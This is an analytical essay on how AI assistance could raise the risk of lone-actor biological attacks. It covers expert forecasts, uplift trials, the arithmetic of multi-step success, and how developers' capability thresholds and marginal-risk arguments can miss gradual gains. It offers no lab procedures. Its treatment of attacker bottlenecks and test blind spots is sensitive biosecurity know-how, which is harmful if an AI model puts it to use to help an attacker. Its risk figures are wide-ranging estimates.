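Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' forecasts, taken literally, imply that the risk had risen to 1.5 percent by then. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question before the results of the Active Site trial, the median was again 0.3 percent. Perhaps people overstate how much a future test result would worry them, or the test turned out to mean less than they had expected.

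The trial result had little effect on most people's estimates. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeed with AI and 5 percent without. The median estimate was then 0.7 percent, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the estimated risk from the initial 0.3 percent. In Righetti's model, the risk rises by a similar factor, 2.2, if the two less trained groups become five times as able and nothing else changes.

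| Forecast | Event | Yearly risk at baseline | Yearly risk with stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone-actor attack, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| His 11 reviewers | Lone-actor attack, over 10,000 deaths | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

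These forecasts agree less than the table suggests. The two surveys cover every human cause, and Parry and colleagues explicitly include laboratory accidents, so some of their 0.3 percent is not terrorism risk. Answers also varied widely around the medians. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 percent and a quarter were at or above 1 percent.

The forecasts are also not independent. Righetti co-wrote the 2025 survey and used its answers for several of his inputs, though he writes that he had not seen its 0.3 percent figure when he made his own estimate. His reviewers, six specialists and five forecasters, read his draft and his numbers before giving their own. This gave them more information but probably moved their answers closer to his.

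The reviewers' individual answers still varied widely, and some of their ranges didn't overlap. Taken separately, the specialists expected a smaller effect than Righetti did. In their median forecast, the number of people able to make a virus rises from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with a rise from 89,000 to 981,000 in his, and yearly deaths rise only from 5,000 to 7,000. One reviewer considered raising the attempt rates for the AI scenario but decided that was "too speculative", and two others made the same point. If they are right, the estimate based on greater ability alone is better.

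### Objections to the multiplication

Critics say such models give guesses false precision. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found that existing studies were often speculative or limited in their methods and transparency, and a formula can't improve the evidence that goes into it. Kempkey and colleagues use a similar product of factors for terrorism but assign them no numerical values. They avoid a formula for the risk of losing control of AI, which is even less certain.

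Righetti's range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 12.75 percent, a factor of 85, so the second decimal place in 1.05 isn't meaningful. History can't narrow the range by much. If the true risk were 0.15 percent a year, there would be a 93 percent chance of getting through 50 years without an epidemic attack, and at 1.05 percent the chance would still be 59 percent. Most of the uncertainty is about factors that appear in both scenarios, so the ratio between the two figures is more reliable than either figure alone, and the overlap between his two ranges doesn't mean that AI might have no effect.

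The steps also depend on one another. Suppose that 10 people in 100 are careful and have a 50 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory and an 80 percent chance of succeeding at everything else, while the other 90 have chances of 1 and 10 percent. The group's averages are 5.9 and 17 percent, and multiplying them predicts one success per 100 people. About four would actually succeed, because the same careful people tend to pass both stages. Righetti warned his reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy", which makes the product of many probabilities too low, and he used his judgement to raise the share not stopped to allow for it. One reviewer found the two stages too intertwined to separate.

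Dependence can also work in the other direction. If people who want to start an epidemic are more disturbed or less disciplined than others with the same education, the average graduate's success rate is too high an estimate of theirs. Another reviewer worried that errors would compound, adding, "I lose track of what I think as I work through."

The model also leaves out organised groups, states, accidents and agents that don't spread from person to person. Righetti accepts that this makes his result more like a lower limit on the total biological risk from AI. Kempkey and colleagues describe another route that the model omits, in which fighters in a war learn practical skills and pass them on. Their example is drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, though they note that this growth began before the first reports that cartel members had sought training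 in Ukraine.

Including groups and states would raise the total risk but could make AI's proportional effect smaller. If they added 0.5 percent a year that AI did not change, AI would raise the total from about 0.7 to 1.9 percent, less than a threefold increase, compared with eightfold without them. If AI helped them too, both the total and the ratio would be higher.

Righetti defends the formula by arguing that people have to make decisions about AI models anyway, and that a simple formula at least opens the assumptions to argument. A company that calls a model's risk acceptable has implicitly estimated the same factors, but nobody else can correct estimates it hasn't written down. This is a good defence as long as the numbers are reported with their ranges, which headlines often omit. The formula also commits sceptics to specific claims. Someone who thinks that the AI scenario would add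 less than 0.01 percent a year must believe that attempt rates are over a hundred times lower than Righetti's, or that his other factors combined are too high by that much, and others can then ask for the evidence.

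## Telling a step change from a small increment

A *step change* is a rise in risk much larger than the rise in accessibility that caused it. If a tool makes an attack twice as easy, a rough doubling of the risk is an increment, though perhaps a serious one, while a thirtyfold rise is a step change.

Accessibility has no natural unit, so whether a gain in it counts as a step change depends partly on how an analyst measures it. A tool that raises someone's chance of completing a task from 50 to 90 percent makes success 1.8 times as likely and failure a fifth as likely. A fivefold rise in risk would be out of proportion to the increase in successes but in proportion to the drop in failures. A step change can also leave the absolute risk tiny, as when a risk rises a thousandfold from one in a billion to one in a million.

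### Steps in series

An attack that requires several steps can become much more likely to succeed when each step becomes somewhat easier. Suppose there are six steps, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of passing each one, regardless of what happens at the others. He succeeds 1.6 percent of the time (0.5 to the sixth power). If his chance at every step rises to 90 percent, a 1.8-fold increase, he succeeds 53 percent of the time, a 34-fold increase.

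The attacker's overall chance of success rises steeply but without a sudden jump. As the chance of completing each step rises from 50 to 90 percent in ten-point increments, the overall chance rises from 1.6 percent to 4.7, 12, 26 and 53 percent. Going from 50 to 60 percent per step triples the overall chance but adds only 3 successes per 100 attempts, while going from 80 to 90 percent doubles it and adds 27. An analyst who looks at ratios will therefore start to worry at a lower per-step chance than one who counts successful attacks.

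Small improvements also compound when they apply to several steps. A tool that raises the chance of success by 10 percent at all six steps raises the overall chance by 77 percent, compared with 10 percent if it helps with only one. A general-purpose chatbot is more likely to help with many steps than a specialised program.

### Bottlenecks

Steps are seldom equally hard. An attacker facing six steps might have a 90 percent chance of completing each of five and a 1 percent chance of completing the other.

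| Change (illustrative) | Average pass rate per step | Chance of passing all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.6% |
| One easy step becomes certain | 77% | 0.7% |
| All five easy steps become certain | 83% | 1% |
| The hard step rises to 50% | 83% | 30% |

Perfecting one easy step raises the attacker's chance of success by only a ninth. Perfecting all five easy steps leaves that chance at 1 percent, while raising the hard step's pass rate to 50 percent brings it to 30 percent, even though both changes have about the same effect on the average pass rate.

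The hard step has become fifty times as easy and the risk has risen fiftyfold, so anyone who had been measuring that step would see a proportionate increase. The change looks like a step change only to people who judged access by an average or by the steps that are easiest to test. *Who Should We Fear More* also concludes that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on attackers.

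Finding the bottleneck is harder than doing the arithmetic. Transformer reports that the barriers to biological attacks are difficult to identify, and that knowing whether AI is lowering them is even harder. Existing tests may also miss the bottleneck. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that they concentrate on the informational stages of an attack, while some of the most consequential physical stages have no agreed test. If the bottleneck is at one of those physical stages, test scores could rise for years with little effect on risk, and an advance that eased the bottleneck could go unmeasured.

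A bottleneck can also disappear because someone finds a way around it. The cyberattack model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives an intruder two ways to gain initial access, so he fails at that stage only if both fail. If a biological attacker had a 1 percent chance by the usual route and a new tool opened another with a 50 percent chance, he would pass that step about half the time, even though a test of the usual route would still show 1 percent.

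Both examples treat the steps as independent, but the same people tend to pass several. Suppose that 10 people in 100 have a 90 percent chance of passing each of six steps, and the other 90 have a 40 percent chance. Then 5.7 percent of people pass all six, nearly all of them from the more capable group. Using the average chance of 45 percent for everyone would give only 0.8 percent. If a tool then raises everyone's chance to 90 percent at each step, successes rise about ninefold, rather than the 64-fold calculated from the average. Correlation between steps therefore makes the starting risk higher and the increase from the tool smaller.

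*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* deals with this by defining each probability as the chance that a given type of attacker passes a stage after passing all the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance of passing every stage. But trials seldom provide them, because they usually test everyone on each task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, multiplying the separate pass rates for the three core tasks gives about 1.2 percent for people with the internet alone and 2.0 percent for people with models. Both figures are far below the shares who completed all three tasks, and the difference between them suggests a gain from the models that didn't appear in those shares.

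### Uneven ability

Even when everyone gets the same help, its effect depends on how many people were just short of the skill they needed. Suppose skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, among 20 million people, about as many as in Righetti's pool of science graduates. About two-thirds of them would then be within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose also, as in the table, that one in 100,000 of the people able to carry out an attack would do so.

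| Skill needed, in standard deviations above average | People able | Expected attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 630 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 455,000 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 million | 32 |

Lowering the bar from four standard deviations above the mean to three multiplies the number of able people by 43. Lowering it from three to two multiplies the number by 17 but adds far more people. Even a small change can matter at the extreme. Lowering the bar from 4 to 3.9 increases the number of able people by about half, although the difference is only a point and a half on a scale like IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points.

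The expected number of attackers rises smoothly from a very small number as the bar falls, but because attackers come in whole numbers, the rise can look like a long calm followed by a sudden change. While the bar falls from four to three standard deviations above average, the country will probably see no attacker. By the time it reaches two, there are several. The expected number passes one at about 2.6, though neither the tool nor the population changes abruptly at that point.

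The size of these ratios depends on the shape of the curve far from the average, where there is almost no data on laboratory skill. *Who Should We Fear More* uses a power law for attackers' power, which puts many more people at the extreme than a bell curve does. If the number of people above a given level falls with the square of that level, halving the required level always quadruples the number who reach it, however high it was. Under a bell curve, the same halving has a larger effect the higher the level was, so part of the step change an analyst finds may come from assuming that curve.

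The ratio also depends on where a group starts. If ability follows a bell curve, Righetti's increase from 1 to 11 percent of science graduates equals lowering the bar by 1.1 standard deviations. The same help would raise a group that started at 0.1 percent to about 2.3 percent, a 23-fold rise instead of an 11-fold one. So a larger ratio for untrained people doesn't necessarily mean the tool helped them more.

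### Attempts that follow success

A step change can also come from people's decisions to try. If a tool makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, and attempts rise in proportion, there are ten times as many attempts and successes rise a hundredfold. More generally, if attempts grow with the chance of success raised to the power k, successes grow with that chance raised to the power 1 + k:

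successes ∝ (chance of success)^(1 + k)

In this model, the number of attempts is proportional to the chance of success raised to the power k. If k is 0, people ignore their chances when deciding whether to try, and a tenfold increase in the chance of success leads to ten times as many successes. If k is 0.5, it leads to about 32 times as many, and if k is 1, a hundred times as many. Righetti assumes that attempts by science graduates double when their ability rises elevenfold, which corresponds to a k of about 0.3.

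k is unlikely to be constant, because under the decision rule attempts jump when people's chances of success reach their break-even point and stop rising once everyone who wants to attack is already trying. The hundredfold figure also assumes that newcomers are as likely to succeed as everyone else.

Attackers' beliefs about their chances can change faster than the chances themselves. Suppose the true chance of success rises from 1 to 10 percent over five years, but would-be attackers still believe it is 1 percent. The number of attempts stays the same, so successes rise gradually to ten times their old level. Then a widely reported attack reveals the true figure, and within weeks there are ten times as many attempts. Successes rise tenfold again, even though no tool improved that month. An analyst who looked only at the latest model release would wrongly attribute the jump to it.

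If people instead overrate a tool that doesn't improve their chances of success, and attempts rise tenfold, successes may also rise tenfold, but not a hundredfold. The extra failures may be the first sign that more people are trying.

### Imitation

Would-be attackers may respond to one another as well as to their tools. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of people he must see rioting before he joins in. Thresholds exist because the chance of arrest falls as a riot grows, and because people differ in what they stand to gain or lose. In this crowd the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

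Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so a slight change in one person shrinks the riot from 100 people to one.

In his notation, F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins in the next period, so

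r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. A gap in the thresholds isn't the only thing that can stop it. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 people. If the standard deviation is 12, the equation gives a riot of about 4. If it is 13, nearly all 100 join in, although the average person is no keener to riot than before.

Granovetter concludes that inferring people's dispositions from what a group does is hazardous. His two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe one as a mob and the other as peaceful citizens watching a troublemaker. Similarly, a long record without biological attacks could mean that few people want to attack, or that people who would follow a first example haven't had one.

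The extreme sensitivity comes partly from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets people deviate a little, so that someone occasionally joins too early or holds back too long. In this version, riots get past small gaps between people's thresholds much more easily, and their size is more predictable. A chance deviation can even start a riot in some crowds without a natural instigator. If would-be attackers are similarly erratic, the absence of an obvious first mover gives limited protection.

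A cascade is less likely in bioterrorism than in a riot, for three reasons. People who plan attacks hide, so they can't see each other as rioters can. A rioter is safer in a larger crowd, but a biological attack would probably prompt tighter controls that make the next one harder. A cascade also needs people at every threshold, and there may be only a handful of would-be attackers in the world.

The calculation used earlier for hijackings, in which each success leads to two more attempts, suits rare events better. Imitation produces a step change only when each attempt already leads to nearly one more. If 40 percent of attempts succeed, each attempt leads to 0.8 more on average, and one original attempt eventually produces 5, including itself. If 48 percent succeed, each leads to 0.96 more and the total is 25. Raising the success rate by a fifth therefore multiplies attempts by five and successes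 by six. But if the success rate rises by a fifth from 4 percent, the total increases only from 1.09 to 1.11.

Evidence from shootings suggests a figure well below that. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, fitted a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. They studied American killings of four or more people between 2006 and 2013, and school shootings between 1998 and 2013. Each mass killing with firearms led to at least 0.30 more on average (margin of error 0.12 to 0.56), and the effect lasted about 13 days. For school shootings the figure was 0.22. At 0.30, each original killing results in a total of about 1.4, including itself, so imitation increases the number of killings by about two-fifths but doesn't make it keep growing.

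Towers and colleagues found no statistically significant contagion among shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggested that these are too common to be sensational. But their central estimate for those shootings is 0.28, almost the same as for the deadlier ones, with a wider margin of error. Their data therefore do not show that more shocking attacks inspire more imitators, which would be the main reason to expect strong imitation after a biological attack.

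Other researchers dispute whether the contagion exists. *When severe violence becomes a script* summarises a study by Lankford and Tomek, which used a different definition and model and found no clustering of mass killings beyond chance. It also cites Fox and colleagues, who found that shootings increase news coverage but that coverage has little detectable short-term effect on shootings. The paper argues that these results don't contradict evidence about individuals, because a person can copy an earlier attacker without the total number of attacks rising.

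Individual cases of copying are easy to find. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* describes a man who attempted a mass shooting at a Californian synagogue in 2019 and mentioned the Pittsburgh synagogue attacker five times in his manifesto. Another man wrote the Pittsburgh attacker's name on his gun before attacking a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022. Both men clearly admired an earlier killer, but they might have attacked anyway. If so, imitation affected their choice of target or style rather than the number of attacks.

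*When severe violence becomes a script* cites the criminologist Ray Surette's conclusion that copycats are more common in property crime, where the media supply usable instructions, than in expressive violence, where few people have the motive. A biological attack needs both instructions and a rare motive, so a first successful attack might encourage people who already want to carry one out, without making others want to.

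### Jumps that come from the measurement

Some apparent steps come from how researchers score models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the basic case, in which a smoothly rising score crosses a pass mark. If successive models score 62, 66, 69 and 71 on a test with a pass mark of 70, only the last passes. It appears to have a new ability, although it improved on its predecessor by 2 points and the second model improved by 4.

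Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument in 2023 about a much-discussed claim that large language models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. A model writes its answer in tokens, small pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. If the chance of getting each token right is p and the answer has L tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is roughly

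p^L

If a model must get all five tokens of an answer right, raising p, its chance of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.9 raises its score from 3 to 59 percent. On the graphs researchers use, where each mark is a tenfold increase in model size, a slow improvement in p can look like a sudden jump in the score.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how it is measured, using arithmetic problems and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When the same answers received partial credit, the jumps became gradual improvements. With many more test problems, small models that had seemed unable to do the task scored above chance. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92 percent of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, one for multiple-choice answers and one that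 required an exact match.

The same formula describes an attack whose steps must all succeed, which limits how far the argument applies to risk. Getting four digits out of five right shows real progress in arithmetic, and all-or-nothing marking hides that progress. But an attacker who completes five steps out of six has usually failed, so the all-or-nothing score describes the outcome correctly and the steep rise in success is real. Partial credit is still useful as a warning, because it rises while the success rate is close to zero.

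Later studies found that some jumps still appear under a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two sets of multiple-choice exams using continuous measures, including the probability a model gives to the right option. Performance still rose sharply once a model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also question the partial-credit measure in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 loses credit for only one token, even though its sum is wrong by 7,000.

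There is also large-scale evidence for gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang, who analysed sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. They also describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size. Near the critical size, the models fell into two clusters, depending on whether they had learned the task. The share of successful models rose smoothly with size, but any single series of models of increasing size could show a jump.

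Zhao's result could reconcile much of the other evidence, but it offers developers little reassurance, because a company usually trains one large model per generation and its users get that model, not the average of 200. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still can't reliably tell which ones reflect a change in a model's internal workings. A model could therefore gain an ability suddenly. Whether that would suddenly change the risk depends on whether lacking the ability was what had stopped people.

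Tests with a limited range can also create or conceal steps. A *floor effect* occurs when a test is too hard to register improvement. If the true success rate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, a test with 20 attempts will probably record no successes at either rate and miss the tenfold gain. If the rate then rises to 10 percent, the test will probably record a success or two, and the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly.

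A *ceiling effect* occurs when a test is too easy to show further improvement. A rise in the success rate per step from 98 to 99.8 percent looks trivial on most graphs, but in a procedure with 100 steps that must all go right, it raises the chance of success from 13 to 82 percent. Tests of routine tasks that nearly everyone passes can therefore miss a large gain in reliability on long procedures.

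The choice of pass mark can even reverse a result. Hong and colleagues set a final criterion and an easier milestone for each laboratory task. People with models did better at the milestone for assembling DNA but slightly worse at the final criterion. When producing a harmless virus, they did slightly worse at the milestone but better at the final criterion. Neither difference in final success was statistically significant, but using only one pass mark per task could have led to a different conclusion about each, depending on the mark chosen.

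A study may also find little or no gain from AI because its comparison group was contaminated. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that people in the group without AI may encounter it in search results, use it at home or hear about it from other participants, all of which shrink the measured gain. The standard asks researchers to state what effects their study had the statistical power to detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of treating uplift as a single yes-or-no question. Such descriptions are a good way to find the bottleneck, but they can't replace numbers when the worry is a rare success, because a small group may contain no successes.

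### Diagnosing a new result

The mechanisms above suggest five checks on any new tool, and a hypothetical trial shows how they fit together. Participants had to plan a task, carry it out in the lab and fix whatever went wrong. For each stage, the table gives the share who passed among those who had passed the earlier stages.

| Group | Planning | Bench work | Repair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
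| Novices without the tool | 40% | 30% | 2% | 0.24% |
| Novices with the tool | 80% | 36% | 2% | 0.58% |
| Trained people without the tool | 80% | 80% | 10% | 6.4% |
| Trained people with the tool | 90% | 80% | 40% | 28.8% |

The analyst should start with the bottleneck, which is repair for both groups. Novices remain at 2 percent on repair, even though the doubling in their planning stands out most in their results. For trained people, the tool does improve repair. If no trial has measured a stage that might be the bottleneck, the analyst should say so and work out the result using several plausible values for that stage.

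The next step is to report the absolute and relative changes together. The tool makes novices 2.4 times as likely to succeed, adding about 3 successes per 1,000 people. It makes trained people 4.5 times as likely to succeed, adding 224 per 1,000. The two measures can also rank stages differently. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the model group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher for growing cells and 6 points higher for producing the harmless virus, but the relative increases were a quarter and about a half, respectively. When someone must pass every stage, the ratio at each stage determines how much the overall chance changes.

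Evaluators also need to plot results by stage and by users' skill. Suppose the invented trial had put 90 novices and 10 trained people in each group and reported only the total. There would have been about one success without the tool and three with it, and readers could easily have put the difference down to chance. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of models varied with reasoning ability, experience of biology or experience of using models. But they could check this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks, where differences in skill would matter most.

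Trials should measure how long a task takes separately from whether people succeed, because a trial with a deadline counts slow people as failures and one without a deadline doesn't show how many would give up. Righetti's estimates of how long people would persist imply that cutting the work from a year to three months would quadruple the number who stay to the end. That increase only matches the fourfold speedup, so it isn't a step change on its own, but it multiplies the other gains. If the invented tool also made the work four times as fast, and the trial had let everyone finish, trained people's successes would rise about 18-fold instead of 4.5-fold.

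The last check is how the number of attempts would change. No uplift trial can measure this, but an analyst can give a range. If the number of attempts stays the same, the rise remains 18-fold. If attempts respond as weakly as Righetti assumes for science graduates, with a k of about 0.3, the rise becomes roughly 43-fold, and if they increase in full proportion, it becomes 324-fold. Investigators could narrow that range by asking people who abandoned earlier plots whether they stopped because the work was too hard and what would have persuaded them to continue.

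## Setting a threshold when every release adds a little

After testing a new model, a developer must decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Companies try to make part of this decision in advance by publishing *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. These thresholds are harder to apply to a long series of models that each improve a little than to a single model that is far more capable than its predecessor.

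### Whom the model must help, and how much

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. The company calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reproduces the wording of OpenAI's thresholds from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so its wording may change.

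| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain a known weapon and use it | None stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Enough to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
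| OpenAI High | "Novice" actors | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enough for an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or for the model to do the whole job itself | None stated |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None stated |

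The lower thresholds all concern roughly the same kind of person, someone with a little technical training but no specialist expertise. They differ more on the baseline. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so it includes everything chatbots have added since. CB-2 excludes whatever help 2023 models already gave. CB-1 has no stated baseline, so testers who chose different ones could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

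None of the three developers states how many times more likely to succeed a person must become for its threshold to be met. Anthropic does use a number in its threshold for AI's effect on AI research, which includes a doubling of the rate of progress, so it evidently doesn't object to numerical thresholds in general.

Even the company that wrote a threshold can struggle to apply it. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes its CB-1 threshold. Its CB-2 threshold at the time covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that "many models already" did so if the definition was read literally, but thought this reading missed the danger it had in mind.

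It replaced the wording in May. CB-2 now covers catastrophes about as bad as COVID-19 as well as worse ones, but the threshold is much harder to cross, because a model must be able to replace a rare specialist rather than just help a team. The new text may well describe the danger better. But when a company rewrites a threshold as its models reach the literal wording, outsiders have a hard time telling how far those models have advanced.

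### Criteria that a trial can test

Amazon has gone further than the others in making such phrases testable. Under Gupta and colleagues' biology criteria, the attacker has some college biology but no degree in it, and the attack must aim to cause 100 or more casualties. The baseline is what that person could achieve with other public tools, which in their trial meant searching the internet with a traditional search engine. They also ask whether the model teaches as well as an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and how reliably it helps different users succeed.

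Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers people with science degrees, including the biology graduates whom Amazon excludes. A model that helped biology graduates a great deal and beginners hardly at all could therefore pass Amazon's test and still cross CB-1. What counts as "public tools" could also change over time. If a later study let its comparison group use free chatbots, the same model would show less uplift without having become any safer.

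*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common minimum that every developer would accept and a shared way to measure it. Developers could still set stricter limits. California's AI safety law currently penalises developers only for breaking their own frameworks, so a vague framework carries little legal risk.

Under the proposed minimum for cyberattacks, a model triggers stronger safeguards once it can complete a standard 32-step simulated attack at all, which no model had done before 2026. To avoid reacting to a single lucky run, the proposal requires the lower end of the margin of error for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the method it specifies, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent, which is enough to trigger the rule.

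A minimum of this kind can't miss a gradual rise, because each model is measured against zero, not against the previous model. Biology has no equivalent for novices, since a few of them succeed with the internet alone. It might have one for a model that runs an automated laboratory by itself, a capability close to part of OpenAI's Critical threshold. For human attackers, according to the proposal, there is still too little evidence to support a number.

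### Ten small rises

Suppose 2 percent of novices can complete some dangerous task, and each new model makes success 15 percent more likely than the last did. The developer requires a full review of any model that raises the success rate by 25 percent or more over the previous model.

| Release | Chance of success | Rise over previous release | Rise over starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | – | – |
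| 1 | 2.3% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 15% | 32% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 15% | 101% |
| 7 | 5.3% | 15% | 166% |
| 10 | 8.1% | 15% | 305% |

After ten releases, novices are four times as likely to succeed, but the rule has never required a review. If the developer had measured each release against the starting point, the second release would have triggered a review.

Small steps are also nearly impossible to measure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2.0 to 2.3 percent, a trial would need about 37,000 people in each group. Detecting the whole rise from 2.0 to 8.1 percent would take only about 200 per group. A developer that tests each model only against the last will therefore keep finding no statistically significant difference. If it records each of those results as "no uplift", its records will show no uplift across all ten steps and miss the whole rise.

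Equal improvements can also add unequal numbers of attempts. If would-be attackers all need about the same chance of success before an attempt seems worthwhile, nine releases might add no attempts and the tenth might add many. It would be odd to hold the tenth developer responsible for all of those attempts, since its model improved by no more than the others.

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a past date, as OpenAI does with 2021 and Anthropic does for CB-2 with 2023. Each new model's measured uplift then includes all the gains made since that date. This is hard to do in practice because search engines now return AI-written answers and people who have used chatbots for years can't forget what they learned, so a comparison group in 2026 is a poor stand-in for the public in 2021. A fixed baseline also stops giving information once models pass the limit. In the example, every model from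 the second onwards is over a 25 percent limit, so the developer would need further limits, perhaps at two and four times the starting rate.

Another remedy is a cumulative limit, which triggers a review once small gains add up to a set amount. Anthropic adopted something similar in October 2024, when its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when a model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The report that accompanies each release can count as such an analysis, so each release may reset the baseline for comparison. Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months, which protects better against gradual growth because the company has to assess the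 risk that remains after safeguards, however small the latest step was.

The remaining option is to limit total risk. This most directly addresses what people care about, but it depends on estimates as uncertain as Righetti's, whose range for the AI scenario spans a factor of 85. Someone also has to divide the total among developers. If society accepts a yearly risk of 1 percent and existing models have brought it to 0.95 percent, the developer of a new model that would add 0.1 percentage points could not release it, even though older models account for almost all of the risk. Companies would then have a reason to release early, before the limit is reached.

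For biology, a fixed baseline with several thresholds above it looks most workable, because it makes the effect large enough to measure and doesn't require anyone to agree on an attempt rate. Estimates of total risk still help decide where to set the thresholds.

### Whether a developer should answer only for what it adds

Many developers would object to all of these remedies, arguing that they should be responsible only for the risk they add. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for measuring this marginal risk for open models, meaning those with published weights. They ask analysts to name a specific threat, describe the risk and the defences that exist without the models, and show how much risk the models add. Analysts should then consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state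 their assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies, they found too little research to establish the marginal risk of open models.

Later that year, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues similarly argued that anyone who claims a model increases biological risk should have a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. On the evidence then available, they concluded that neither language models nor biological design tools posed an immediate risk.

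These are good rules for evidence because they stop a critic from blaming a model for help that people could already get from a library. Both papers predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so their negative findings are dated, but their methods are still sound. Both methods can also be used with a fixed baseline. Kapoor and colleagues compare models with existing technology, so the result depends on the date chosen for the comparison. If the baseline is the internet before language models, the gains of ten releases count in full, but if it is last month's best open model, almost no gain will ever count.

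The objection has more force when several developers have equally capable models. Suppose five companies offer models that together raise the yearly risk of an epidemic attack from 0.2 to 1.4 percent, and an attacker needs only one of them. If any one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another and the risk would stay at 1.4 percent. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, even though most of the 1.2-point increase would disappear if all five introduced effective safeguards.

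Marginal risk therefore shows whether one company's restraint would help, given what the others do. It doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable or what a law should require, because a government can bind all five companies at once. A company's marginal risk can also change when its model doesn't. If the other four add safeguards, the fifth company's marginal risk rises from zero to nearly the whole 1.2 points.

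Anthropic's policy has moved towards the marginal view. Until February 2026, the company promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal comparison to justify going ahead, the policy requires it to explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. If it relies heavily on that comparison, the board and an independent trust that oversees the company must both approve.

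Biology is largely exempt from this shift. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to at least its existing protections at both biological thresholds, regardless of what competitors do. This exception is sensible because a safeguard against weapons costs a company far less than withholding a model, and it becomes more valuable as others adopt it.

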